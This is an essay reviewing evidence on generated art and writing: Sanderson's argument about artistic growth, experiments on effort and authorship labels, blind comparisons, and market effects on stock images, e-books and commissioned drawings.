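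Brandon Sanderson argues that making art changes the person who makes it. He began his first novel, *White Sand Prime*, at 19, writing longhand in Korea, and he calls it part rip-off of *Dune*, part *Les Misérables* and part *The Wheel of Time*. He says that anyone in his audience could now prompt a program to produce a better book. But he wrote four more before *Elantris*, and he remembers learning something from each, such as tighter plots in the third and twists in the fourth. By *Elantris*, he had become the author he is now. A finished book, he says, is in a way "a receipt" or a diploma, and "the process of creating art makes art of you." A program can't benefit in this way, because writing a story doesn't change it.

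The last point is nearly right. A program's weights normally stay the same while it writes for a user, though developers sometimes adjust them by having a program write and then grading the results. Sanderson's account of himself is harder to check. He tells the story of his early books knowing how it ended, and audiences don't hear keynotes from people who gave up after five unpublished novels. He also has a stake in the argument. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, mentions in *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art* that Sanderson's own company runs the conference. A novelist whose books may soon compete with generated ones also has a reason to say that the book was never the main thing. But his most striking concessions, that programs can already outdo his first novel and may someday outdo his best, go against his interest, which makes them easier to believe.

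He does have some evidence from writing the talk itself. He says he worked out why he objects to generated art only by writing about it, which is Alain's claim applied to an argument. An experiment also gives a little support to the idea that people take less away from writing they hand over. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write short essays, a third of them with ChatGPT, a third with a search engine and a third with neither. Afterwards, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their first essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. This shows that they remembered less of one essay, but the study didn't test whether someone who writes this way for ten years becomes a worse novelist.

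Even if Sanderson is right that making something improves the maker, that doesn't mean the work is better for it. Writing *White Sand Prime* did him a great deal of good, but he called the book "truly awful." Painting watercolors may be the best part of an amateur's week even if the paintings aren't good.

Sanderson goes further and says the most important change art makes is in the artist. This is hard to reconcile with his own story, in which the early books matter because writing them taught him to write good ones. If the later books had no great value to readers, it would be unclear what he had been learning to do. Newport gives readers a larger part. He thinks of art as communication, in which a writer uses the page to pass a state of mind to someone else, and he finds the idea of reading a novel by a language model absurd because nobody would be communicating with the reader.

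Sanderson also says that refining a program's output won't make anyone an artist, because people who haven't struggled with a book lack the skill to refine that output. Bennett Miller's prints fit this claim well, since he had already trained his eye by directing feature films before he used DALL-E. A beginner who starts with the program has no such training and may not get it.

Eisikovits and Stubbs suggest a compromise in which artists use programs to stimulate their thinking but still do most of the work. A game designer might ask DALL-E for pictures of a Renaissance town with a steampunk twist, then design the town. This would preserve most of the practice that Sanderson values. But the Chicago students' originality was most closely related to what they did before they drew, when they picked objects up, looked through them and tried different arrangements. A designer who starts with the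 program's picture of the town leaves some of this exploration to the program.

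## Experiments on how people value effort and human authorship

Sanderson's argument concerns how making a work affects the maker, but audiences rarely see the work being made. A reader gets a finished book with the author's name on it, and may learn from an interview how long it took to write. Psychologists have tested whether such information changes people's opinion of a work by showing everyone the same work and varying what they say about it, such as how many hours it took or whether a person made it. In other experiments, they compare human and generated works without saying who or what made them.

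### Hours of work

*The effort heuristic* (Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues, 2004) reports three experiments on the habit of judging a thing better when you believe it took more work. In one, people read a poem after hearing that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those who heard 18 liked it more, rated it better and thought a magazine should pay more for it. In another, people saw two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half heard that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half heard the reverse. People preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought that one had. Self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as everyone else did.

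The remaining experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armor. People rated a piece higher when told that it had taken the smith 110 hours rather than 15, and the hours made more difference when the picture was blurry than when it was sharp. This suggests that people use effort partly as a clue to quality they can't see for themselves. If they valued the smith's labor only for its own sake, the hours should have mattered just as much with the sharp picture.

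Nearly twenty years later, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the painting and poem experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*. The painting result held up, but the poem result did not, and a revised second attempt with participants from a different online pool gave mixed results. The results may differ because people who saw the paintings could compare 4 hours with 26, while each reader of the poem was told only one number, and few people know whether 18 hours is a long time to spend on a poem.

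The effect also depends on what people believe about art. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, led some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent, openly in one experiment and by changing the order of the questions in the other. Only participants led to think of effort took long hours as a sign of quality. To someone who thinks talent is what counts, a painter who needs 26 hours may just be slow. So learning that a program made a picture in seconds need not lower people's opinion of it, unless they already think that good pictures take time.

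### Dividing the money between the idea and the labor

Effort also affects how people would settle the stranger's fifty-fifty offer to the novelist. *Ideas are cheap* (Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova, 2018) put a version of it to 1,463 adults in seven studies. Sally thinks of an idea for a picture and tells Anna how to make it, and Anna does. When the two fought over who got to take the picture home, 102 of 142 people gave it to Anna. Another group divided $1,700 that a friend had offered for the picture, and on average gave Anna $1,049 and Sally $651. In a later study, people who imagined supplying the idea themselves still gave 56 percent of the money to the friend who did the work. The researchers also asked 27 German judges, and 18 of the 22 who answered gave the picture to its maker, although they split the money almost evenly.

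The story favors Sally, since she tells Anna how to make the picture rather than only supplying a premise. Even so, most people gave Anna the larger share. The split of roughly 60 to 40 is closer to the stranger's proposal than to the Writers Guild's 25 percent for story and 75 percent for screenplay. In an earlier study of children, six-year-olds, unlike adults, favored the person with the idea.

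Burgmer and colleagues attribute the adults' preference mainly to perceived effort, which is easier to picture in someone drawing than in someone thinking. They also found that people praised the maker more than the person with the idea when the product turned out well, but blamed the maker less when it turned out badly. If people had judged only who contributed more to the result, the maker should have received more of the blame as well.

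This evidence bears on who deserves credit, not on how good the picture is, but it does conflict with one hopeful prediction. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023) argues that automating art need not lower people's regard for human art, and quotes the painter James Whistler's remark that an artist "is not paid for his labor but for his vision." The adults who divided the $1,700 paid more for the labor than for the idea, at least when different people supplied them. None of them had to decide what the idea was worth when a program did the drawing. If perceived effort drives the division, they might have given Sally all the money in that case but thought the picture deserved a smaller sum.

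### Originals and copies

In 2012 the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom published experiments on why people value an original artwork more than an identical duplicate. Currie summarizes the two explanations they offered. On the performance explanation, people value the original as the result of a creative act, and copying it is a lesser act. This is close to the achievement theory. On the contagion explanation, people value the original because the artist touched it, just as they value a celebrity's autograph or baby shoes.

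Contagion may matter for an oil painting, but it has little to do with a novel or a song, because the author has touched hardly any of the copies that people buy. The performance explanation applies to all three. Many experiments on AI labels use music, writing or pictures on a screen, so no artist has touched what the participants see or hear. If an AI label lowers ratings in these experiments too, contagion can't be the main reason.

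Currie thinks contagion is no help in serious criticism, but he takes the preference for originals as a sign that ordinary people, including those with little interest in art, value works partly for their history. He also says that how a work was made can be evidence that it is good, as the smith's 110 hours were for people shown a blurry picture, or can itself be a reason to appreciate the work. Currie holds that facts about how shoes were made need only be evidence, whereas for art they are also reasons.

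### The same work with a different label

The label effect is the change in people's rating of a work when they learn who or what made it. The best summary of this effect for pictures is De Rooij's *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones). According to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep*, it covers experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024 and compares the responses of people who believed a picture came from an AI with those of people who saw a human label or no label.

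De Rooij grouped the results by what the participants were judging. Researchers usually express differences in ratings in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary, and by convention call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate.

| What viewers judged | Studies | Effect sizes | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as color and brightness | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
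| Emotion and liking | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |
| Knowledge and meaning | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |

An AI label reduces how meaningful a picture seems more than how appealing. The size of the effect varied with viewers' age and the style of the art, and so much variation remained unexplained that De Rooij doubts the bias is a fixed feature of how people see AI art.

Newer studies vary just as much. In *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence* (2025), 92 people rated artworks that the researchers credited either to humans or to AI. The average impression rating was 5.12 for works credited to humans and 4.47 for those credited to AI, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, well above moderate. Crediting works to AI clearly lowered ratings of how sincere and moving they were, but the drop in beauty ratings was less clear.

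*Where does the bias begin?* (2026) found a smaller gap, with an average liking of 5.29 for pictures labeled human and 5.03 for pictures labeled AI. Whether a picture showed something recognizable mattered more than twice as much as its label. Some participants also received a cue to help them interpret the pictures. The label gap was 0.40 points without the cue and, judging from the overall average, about 0.12 with it. People who had help finding meaning in a picture seem to have relied less on knowing whether a person had intended any.

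In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025), 556 people compared prose passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some participants saw no author labels, some saw true ones and some saw false ones. The labels shifted people's judgments by 13.7 percentage points toward the text they believed a human had written. Thirteen AI models given the same task showed a bias of 34.3 points toward the human label.

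Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, labeled short stories as written by a human or an AI and found no reliable difference in how creative, original or enjoyable readers thought them, or in whether readers would recommend them. The labels did change how long readers thought the stories had taken to write. They typically guessed about 148 minutes for a story labeled human and far less for one labeled AI. Readers who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more, even among those who thought an AI had written it. This doesn't establish that the assumed effort caused the enjoyment, because readers who enjoy a story may conclude that somebody worked hard on it.

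A rating scale can also miss a preference, because someone may give two works the same score and still prefer one of them. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025), one experiment had 250 people rate pictures on a scale and another had 102 people choose between two pictures at a time. The results conflicted, and the preference for human art appeared in the direct choices.

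Survey evidence on willingness to pay for human-made work is limited. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026) report that 72.9 percent of 70 respondents would pay more for human-made work than for AI work. The survey asked this as a single yes-or-no question, with no price and nothing to buy. The abstract describes the respondents as university students, but only 71.4 percent were. The sample was also 72.9 percent men, and the researchers chose people who regularly look at digital creative work, so the result can't be generalized to the public.

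Another survey question asked respondents to choose between human work with visible effort and AI work with no record of its process, so the answers can't show whether people cared about the human or the effort. The average answer was 1.73 on a five-point scale from "definitely human" to "definitely AI." Sultana and colleagues read this as a weak preference, but if the scale started at 1 for "definitely human," it is a strong one. They also report that signs of effort improved opinions of AI work, though they had no comparison group that saw the work without them. Among the signs of effort, respondents picked videos of the process most often and mistakes less often.

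### Works without labels

Experiments that hide who made each work test the works themselves, or nearly so. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalyzes two large sets of blind judgments, one of poems and one of pictures. The poem judgments come from an experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery. Participants read five poems by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and Dorothea Lasky, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the styles of other poets. The 230 people who received no information about the authors rated the generated poems higher in quality, at 5.30 against 4.18 on a seven-point scale. They then guessed who had written each poem and were right 47.3 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

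Ordinary readers liked ChatGPT 3.5's poems better than Shakespeare's and Dickinson's. This is awkward for Chiang's claim in 2024 that a program which averages other writers' choices produces bland prose, especially since the model was already old when his essay appeared. Chiang could reply that ordinary readers often like bland poems. Chaucer's English is six hundred years old, and a poem that is easy to follow has an advantage with someone who must rate ten in one sitting. Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, point out that the studies they review all concern untrained observers, not critics or artists.

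The experiment also couldn't detect blandness that shows only across several poems. Howey's three chatbot poems each seemed competent alone, and their sameness was apparent only when they were read together. The generated poems in the experiment imitated five different poets, which would have hidden any such sameness. The result is therefore good evidence that casual readers don't find a single generated poem worse, but weak evidence about what they would think of a whole book of them. It also doesn't show how a generated novel would compare with a human one, though the generated passages that fooled Sanderson suggest that even a professional can't always recognize generated writing from a page or two.

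Experiments with pictures have had similar results. In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 made by humans and 26 by AI, and asked readers which were which. More than 11,000 people took the test, and the median score was 60 percent. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, a 2026 paper on resistance to AI art, likewise reports that viewers can detect generated pictures at better than chance, while readers struggle to detect generated poetry. Chen and colleagues found that AI pictures made up 55.6 percent of the pictures people named as their favorite, against 52.2 percent of the other pictures those people had judged. The most popular picture, *Riverside Cafe*, was AI-generated.

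However, neither set of pictures was typical. The human pictures were well-regarded works, some from the fifteenth century. The AI pictures came from people who make AI art, and the blog's author had screened out those with obvious defects like garbled text. The test therefore measures what a skilled user can select, and is weak evidence about the first result a casual user gets from a short prompt.

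### What people assume about a work they love

People form beliefs about who made a work even when the label is hidden, and *Beauty Is Human* is mainly about those beliefs. Chen and colleagues analyzed the answers of the 9,152 people who had named a favorite picture and judged whether a human made it. These participants said a human had made their own favorite 76.6 percent of the time, while others said so of the same pictures 54.6 percent of the time.

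Part of that difference could arise because some people call everything human, or because some pictures look human to everybody. Chen and colleagues removed both influences with a statistical model that amounts to this:

chance of answering "human" = the person's general tendency + the picture's general appearance + β if the picture is the person's favorite

They estimated β at 22.1 percentage points. If someone's habits and a picture's looks together gave a 50 percent chance of the answer "human," the chance would rise to about 72 percent if the picture was that person's favorite. The estimate was almost the same for AI favorites (21.8) and human ones (22.4). It was positive for all 50 pictures, ranging from 5.3 to 38.1. Few people believed a human had made the AI picture *Ancient Gate*, but 22 percent of those who loved it did, compared with 9 percent of everyone else.

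Recognizing famous paintings explains little of this effect, which was just as large among the 4,704 people who had seen none of the pictures before. A love of classical painting, combined with an assumption that classical-looking pictures are human-made, also explains little of it, since the difference was still 19 to 20 points when favorites were compared only with similar pictures. Self-described art experts showed the effect as strongly as other people. It nearly disappeared only among people who called AI art their job or greatest passion, a group of just 63.

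People who disliked AI art were the most accurate overall at judging whether a person or AI had made a picture, at 63.9 percent. Of the 1,106 who rated AI art lowest, 47 percent picked an AI picture as their favorite, compared with 60 percent of those who rated it highest. Yet four in five of the low raters who picked an AI picture believed a human had made it. This was partly because the AI pictures they chose looked human-made to everyone, but even for the same picture, they were about 9 percentage points more likely than AI art's admirers to say a human had made it.

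The pattern was the same in the poetry experiment, where readers rated each poem's quality before guessing its author. Each additional point of quality raised the chance that they guessed "human" by 11.5 percentage points, for generated and human poems alike. Relying on quality misled them, since the generated poems had higher ratings.

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for the link between enjoying a work and believing that a human made it. People may enjoy a work more because they already suspect that a human made it. They may instead infer a human maker from their enjoyment, assuming that only a person could have moved them. Something in the work, such as an apparent intention, may cause both the enjoyment and the belief. Or people may want their two answers to agree.

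Some participants did infer authorship from a picture's merit. Of the explanations that mentioned beauty, emotion or meaning, 80 percent came with the answer "human," compared with only 22 percent of those that used words like "generic" or "soulless." However, explanations that mentioned merit made up just 1.7 percent of the total, and far more mentioned things like badly drawn hands. Opinions of AI art give some support to the first explanation, that believing a picture is AI-made lowers people's liking for it. The effect was strongest among people who disliked AI art, at 24.8 points, and fell to 16.6 among its admirers. But it persisted among admirers, and the data can't establish whether the liking or the belief came first.

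The study has other limits. Its picture judges were volunteers from one blog's readership, and they named a favorite only after guessing the source of every picture. Chen and colleagues also did not register their analysis in advance. To separate the first two explanations, they suggest an experiment that reminds people of another source of their pleasure, such as a good mood. The reminder should weaken people's belief in a human maker if they infer it from their pleasure, but it should change little if they enjoy works more because they believe a human made them.

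### Prejudice or a correct response

Porter and Machery's experiment allows the clearest comparison of the three kinds of evidence because it also included 466 people who were told who had supposedly written the poems. Those told the name of a poet rated the poems 0.81 points higher than those told "an AI program." Without labels, the generated poems scored 1.12 points higher than the human ones. If the two effects simply add up, honestly labeled generated poems would still lead honestly labeled human poems by about 0.3 points, nearly three-quarters less than without labels. The 0.81 points also include any effect of a famous name, since the human label named a poet such as Dickinson.

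Readers' guesses about authorship had almost the same effect as labels. Among readers who received no information, poems they believed to be human scored 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be generated. This can't explain the generated poems' 1.12-point lead, because readers took them for human only slightly more often than they did the human poems, 61 percent of the time against 55. Even if the belief caused the whole 0.89-point difference, the gap between 61 and 55 percent would account for about 0.05 points of the lead.

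When a label lowers a rating, the words or colors haven't changed, so the drop must come from what people believe about how a person or machine made the work. People disagree about whether that belief should affect the rating.

People who call the preference for human-made work a prejudice can point to which people hold it. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* describes an experiment with two AI-made paintings, in which participants felt less awe at the one labeled as AI. The whole difference came from people who believe that creativity is uniquely human. In the picture test, many people who thought AI art was bad loved an AI picture when they believed a human had made it, so their low opinion could not have come from looking at that picture. Haverals thinks that the models' bias comes from human culture, and a program has no obvious stake in whether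 a person wrote a story. But models can pick up both sound and unsound opinions from human writing, so their bias shows that the opinion is common, not whether it is right.

One can also argue that people who rate a work lower when it is labeled as AI are responding to a fact about it. A widow whose wedding ring a jeweler has secretly replaced with an identical one will mind when she finds out, and nobody would call her biased against the new ring. Currie's view that facts about how art is made are reasons to appreciate it supports treating a poem the same way, as do the philosophers' arguments about forgery. The effects of AI labels fit this interpretation fairly well, because a label lowers a picture's apparent meaning more than its appeal, and meaning should be affected most if nobody meant anything by the picture. In a study reported in The Decoder's *People like human art more than AI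 art, but it's complicated*, all the pictures came from AI, and people were more likely to believe and value a story behind a picture when they thought a human had made it. Believing the story also made them enjoy the picture's look more. Someone who learns that there was no artist and no such story has a good reason to revise that opinion.

No experiment can decide between these interpretations, because researchers can call a rating mistaken only if they know the correct one. Treating the blind rating as correct makes every drop after the label an error, but it assumes that how a work was made doesn't affect its value. If researchers instead assume that it does, the informed rating is correct and the blind raters were missing something. More participants or better scales wouldn't help. The belief that creativity is uniquely human raises the same problem. It explains who marks AI art down,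 but whether it makes them prejudiced depends on whether the belief is true.

Experiments can still reveal particular mistakes. Someone who says that generated pictures always look soulless, and then picks the generated *Riverside Cafe* as a favorite, is wrong about how they look. If the person instead says they want someone to have meant something by the picture, they have guessed wrong about who made it, but their taste isn't mistaken. Judging a work only by the hours spent on it is an error on both Currie's view and a strict formalist's. Both views also count it as an error to see different color or brightness in a painting because of its label, since the label can't alter the paint. De Rooij's meta-analysis found this effect to be small but real.

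## What cheap generation has done to prices, variety and esteem

People in laboratory experiments judge works they didn't look for and don't have to buy. Since 2022, generated works have also competed with other works on websites that record what people post, like and pay for. Researchers have used these records to test whether prices, variety and esteem have fallen.

### Artists who took up image generators

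Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied more than 53,000 artists and four million pictures on a large art-sharing site. They identified about 5,800 artists who had started using text-to-image programs, based on tags on their pictures or posts in communities for AI art. To separate the programs' effect from a general rise in activity on the site, they compared the change in each adopter's work with the change over the same months among artists who hadn't adopted the programs.

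The average adopter posted about 7 extra pictures in the first month and 15 in the second. The increase then shrank but didn't disappear. The share of views that led someone to mark an adopter's picture as a favorite also rose, from about 2 percent before adoption to about 3 percent after six months.

Zhou and Lee measured the novelty of each picture's subject by having one program describe the picture in words and another turn the description into a point in a mathematical space, where similar subjects lie close together. A subject counts as novel if its point is far from those of earlier pictures. They measured visual style separately, from the images themselves. Adopters' average picture became less novel in both subject and style. Their most novel subjects became slightly more novel, but their most novel styles became less so.

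Adopters who branched out into new subjects tended to earn more favorites, including some whose earlier work had been conventional. Zhou and Lee suggest that thinking of subjects and filtering the results may matter more than manual skill once a program handles the execution. The scarcity reading, on which ideas were worth little because few people could carry them out, predicts the same. But favorites are free to give, and this part of the study shows only a correlation. An artist who thinks hard about subjects may also edit more carefully. Zhou and Lee never saw the pictures that artists rejected, so their point about filtering is a guess, though a sensible one.

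A follow-up weakens the case for the scarcity reading. In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) looked for pictures whose subjects lay at the outer edge of everything artists had depicted, like the pins a rubber band would touch if it were stretched around all the pins on a board. Artists using AI contributed 2.2 percent more of these pictures than similar artists who didn't, but 2.1 percent fewer when the researchers recalculated as if both groups had posted the same number of pictures.

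The programs let artists make more attempts without making each attempt more likely to produce something new. If many people had excellent ideas that they couldn't draw, we would expect that rate to rise. The gains did spread, however. Among AI users, the share of novel pictures that came from the top tenth of contributors fell from nearly 35 percent to about 23 percent by late 2023. Zhou and colleagues caution that the site serves hobbyists and that they measured the pictures' novelty but not their quality.

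### Better stories that are more alike

In the best-known experiment on variety, GPT-4 supplied the ideas and people did the writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had help.

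Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than stories by people writing alone, and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness, which here meant suiting the audience and being worth developing into a book. The writers also took a test of verbal creativity, in which they listed ten words as unrelated as possible. Low scorers gained the most and caught up with the high scorers, who gained almost nothing. A premise can evidently improve a story, which is some evidence against the view of novelists who call ideas worthless, although a three-sentence premise makes up much more of an eight-sentence story than of a novel.

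The stories written with access to AI ideas also resembled one another more. With one idea available, average similarity rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a tenth of the roughly 8-point range covered by the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by asking for ideas while readers get a narrower selection of stories.

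It matters whether the sameness comes from the ideas or the sentences. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) separated the two by having 285 students each write two 1,000-word stories on different days. The students wrote one alone and the other with ChatGPT 3.5, under one of three randomly assigned arrangements. The researchers then scored each story's similarity to the others written in the same way.

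| How the students wrote | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Alone, on the first day | 0.647 |
| Student did the idea and outline, program drafted and edited | 0.710 |
| Student and program worked together throughout | 0.743 |
| Program did everything, student approved or rejected | 0.779 |

Stories were most alike when the program also supplied the ideas. But when students came up with the idea and outline themselves, similarity still rose nearly half as much as when they handed over everything. Some of the sameness therefore seems to come from execution, when the program chooses the details. The comparison with the first day is the weaker one because everyone wrote alone first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the second story. The model was also old by the time the study appeared.

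In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) gave some participants a newer model, GPT-5 mini, to use as they liked. In one trial 200 people wrote short stories, and in another 400 wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half the participants in each trial could earn a bonus for originality and half for technical quality. Most of those with access to the model asked it for at least one complete draft, and the drafts were very similar, with many of the stories opening on "I woke up." Participants then rewrote the drafts, which restored much of the lost variety. The AI-assisted pitches were more varied when the bonus was for originality. The stories showed a similar difference, but it could have been due to chance. In both trials, people using AI produced less varied work than people writing alone.

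Participants who were rewarded for originality kept using the program but copied less of its text, and much of the variety they regained seems to have come from their own edits. People with more experience of AI tools relied more on the program's suggestions and wrote more similar texts, so practice may not solve the problem. AI may also reduce variety in drawing. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), participants sketched characters for a chatbot, and those using Midjourney produced fewer and less varied ideas than those with no aid.

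These experiments compare groups of about the same size. In a market, easier execution also increases the number of works, so buyers may find more variety overall even if each work is more conventional.

### Stock images

Stock images are ready-made pictures that companies license for articles and advertisements. In December 2022 one of the largest websites selling them began to accept AI-generated images if sellers labeled them, but it still banned those containing brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used the keywords covered by the ban as a comparison group. If sales of landscape images changed and sales of images of branded goods didn't, the new policy was probably responsible. The comparison isn't perfect, because photographers who gave up on landscapes could have moved to branded goods.

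After the change, the number of active sellers rose by 88 percent and the number of new images each month by 78 percent. Variety rose by 28 to 35 percent, depending on the measure. Total sales rose by 39 percent, so buyers were willing to license the generated images. But sales of images made without AI fell substantially, and the number of people selling them fell by about 23 percent.

The site sets one price structure for all images, so an oversupply couldn't lower the price of any particular picture. Instead, each picture became less likely to sell. This reduces a photographer's income much as a lower price would, because the photographer earns money only when someone licenses the picture.

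In small, specialized markets, production shifted almost entirely from photographs to generated images. Sellers who didn't use AI fared better with pictures of people, probably because the site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears, which may be harder to get for a generated face. Goldberg and Lam think such legal differences and clear labels help generated and non-generated images coexist.

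Execution also matters less to buyers of stock images than to buyers of any other kind of picture. A journalist who needs an image of a woman filling up her car for an article about gas prices can describe nearly everything the image has to do. Results from this market therefore may not apply directly to pictures people buy to look at.

### Books on Amazon

Books are a harder test because readers spend hours with the sentences. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 a month in late 2025. The underlying paper, Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), found that books containing AI text made up more than half of 2025 releases and that people read them less than other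 books. Average ratings and sales ranks worsened, but the number of modestly popular books rose because so many more came out. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers benefited slightly overall.

They also found that authors who were already active before these programs spread have published more since, while their output of books written without AI has stayed stable. This is some evidence against the fear that large amounts of generated work would soon discourage people from writing, but it doesn't cover people who might have started writing and didn't.

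Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied how AI-generated books affect other people's sales. They ran the full text of 14,419 mostly self-published novels through a program that detects AI writing and matched the results to daily sales. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20 percent of the sample but earned 11.3 percent of the revenue in their first months. Their share of all sales still grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by mid-2026. A few did very well, and one pen name's eight titles took in $1.7 million before Amazon's cut.

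The study's largest growth figures are its least reliable. The number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and revenue grew 8.9-fold, but the sample includes only books released since January 2023. It therefore began with very few titles and was bound to grow quickly, and by the end it contained many older books, which usually sell less than new ones. It is fairer to compare only revenue from each book's preorders and first 90 days on sale. By that measure, revenue per book fell between 2023 and 2025 in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text it fell in seven of eight, so the drop can't come only from low-earning generated books pulling down the average.

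Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI-generated books drew money and attention away from other books. Their best evidence comes from the exception, which is fantasy, supernatural and horror novels. AI text reached these latest and least, and those without any earned 35 percent more, which makes a general slump in self-publishing a less likely explanation. But this is only one genre, and a shift in taste toward fantasy could have produced the same pattern. The researchers describe their comparisons as associations. Unlike the stock-image site, Amazon had no comparable group of books from which it kept AI out.

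### Work to order

Most of the evidence about commissions and freelance jobs shows what happened but doesn't isolate the cause. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) cites a study by Demirci and colleagues, who found that job postings for writing and image creation on freelance platforms dropped significantly after ChatGPT and the image generators appeared. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 verified professionals, who overwhelmingly reported harm, including fewer job opportunities and pressure from clients and bosses to use generative AI. Most of them strongly opposed the technology, and that opposition may have affected what they blamed for lost work.

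Easier execution can also lower the quality of work clients still pay for. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave professional illustrators AI assistance and found that it sped up their early progress but made further effort much less rewarding. Many chose to save time and accept a worse final picture. An illustrator who gets a decent result in the first hour and little improvement in the second has more reason to stop than when the first hour produced only a sketch.

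### A machine that never runs out

None of these figures quite measures esteem, since people can buy a picture without thinking much of it. In the conversation that Erickson published, Chiang asks people who love painting to imagine a machine that makes a new, profoundly moving picture each time they press a button. He doubts that they could respond with rapture to every picture, because knowing that the next one is a press away would make them regard each as disposable, in a way that nobody regards *Guernica*. Chiang concludes that some of the value of art lies outside the object, in the context in which somebody made it and somebody sees it. An AI enthusiast might instead call the reaction a prejudice, since no measurement would distinguish the machine's pictures from a museum's.

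The example combines two things that might spoil the rapture, knowing where the pictures come from and seeing too many of them. A visitor who hurried past a thousand masterpieces in an hour wouldn't be enraptured either. Testing Chiang's claim would require showing the person only one picture from the machine. Some people would still feel that it was disposable, but that reaction seems much less certain than when they generate pictures all afternoon.

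Prints and photographs show that people can esteem things that are easy to multiply. Publishers printed thousands of copies of Hokusai's *Great Wave*, and one sold at Christie's in 2023 for about $2.8 million. Chiang's machine is more like a camera than a print run, because it makes a different picture each time. People now take so many photographs that they forget most of them, but they still admire Ansel Adams's. So an endless supply seems to lower the value of ordinary pictures without lowering the value of every picture of their kind.

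Chiang could accept this and say that people admire Adams partly because he was there and made his choices, which is the kind of context the machine lacks. The history of photography therefore counts against Chiang's claim about endless supply but doesn't refute his conclusion about context. It doesn't establish that conclusion either, since Adams's pictures also look better than most.

Sellers of expensive art are relying on context to support its value. Anny Shaw, writing for Art Basel in July 2026, expects scarcity, authorship and reputation to matter even more as generated images fill the internet. Art Basel runs art fairs, so it would benefit if this were true. Shaw worries that the money will go mostly to technology companies and a few famous artists. That could happen even if the public still valued human art highly, because unknown artists lack the reputation that buyers pay for.

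### When polish stops showing that anyone took trouble

Unknown artists could once also distinguish themselves by doing visibly careful work. Economists call an act a signal when it reveals a hidden quality because people without that quality would find the act too difficult or expensive to copy. A clean, well-proportioned drawing of a hand was better evidence of years of practice than the artist's own claim, because few people could draw one without that practice.

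Suppose 100 people advertise character drawings with polished samples, and 95 of them drew the samples themselves. Then 200 people who can't draw post generated samples of the same standard. Now only 95 of the 300, about a third, drew their own. The original drawings are as good as before, but a client can infer much less from them about the seller's skill. This doesn't matter to a client who cares only about how the picture looks, but one who wanted a particular person's skill or attention will either pay less or ask for other evidence.

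The loss falls partly on people who never use the programs, because their polish now counts for less too. It also gives people who do use them a reason not to say so. None of the novels Chakrabarty and colleagues studied came with a disclosure of whether it contained AI text. The researchers suspect that this lack of disclosure helped the generated novels, but they had no data to test this.

### Proving that a person drew it

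*But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chinese online community where the search for other evidence has gone furthest. Members pay artists to draw anime-style characters, often ones they have invented, for birthdays or profile pictures. Like the stranger with an idea for a novel, they have an idea and need someone to execute it, but they expect to pay for the execution rather than share the proceeds. They know a program would draw the character cheaply, but they hire people because they value the labor and the conversations with the artist. They are most upset when they pay for handwork that nobody did.

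When someone suspects an artist of using AI, either side can propose a livestreamed drawing bet, called an *AI duidu*. Both put up money, commonly two or three times the price of a commission, and a third person holds it. The accuser sets a subject similar to the disputed picture, often revealing it only after the stream begins so the artist can't generate a picture in advance. The artist then draws for about two hours while viewers watch the screen and sometimes a second camera pointed at the artist's hands. People who can prove they are established artists or experienced customers then vote on whether the artist used AI. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided that the artist had.

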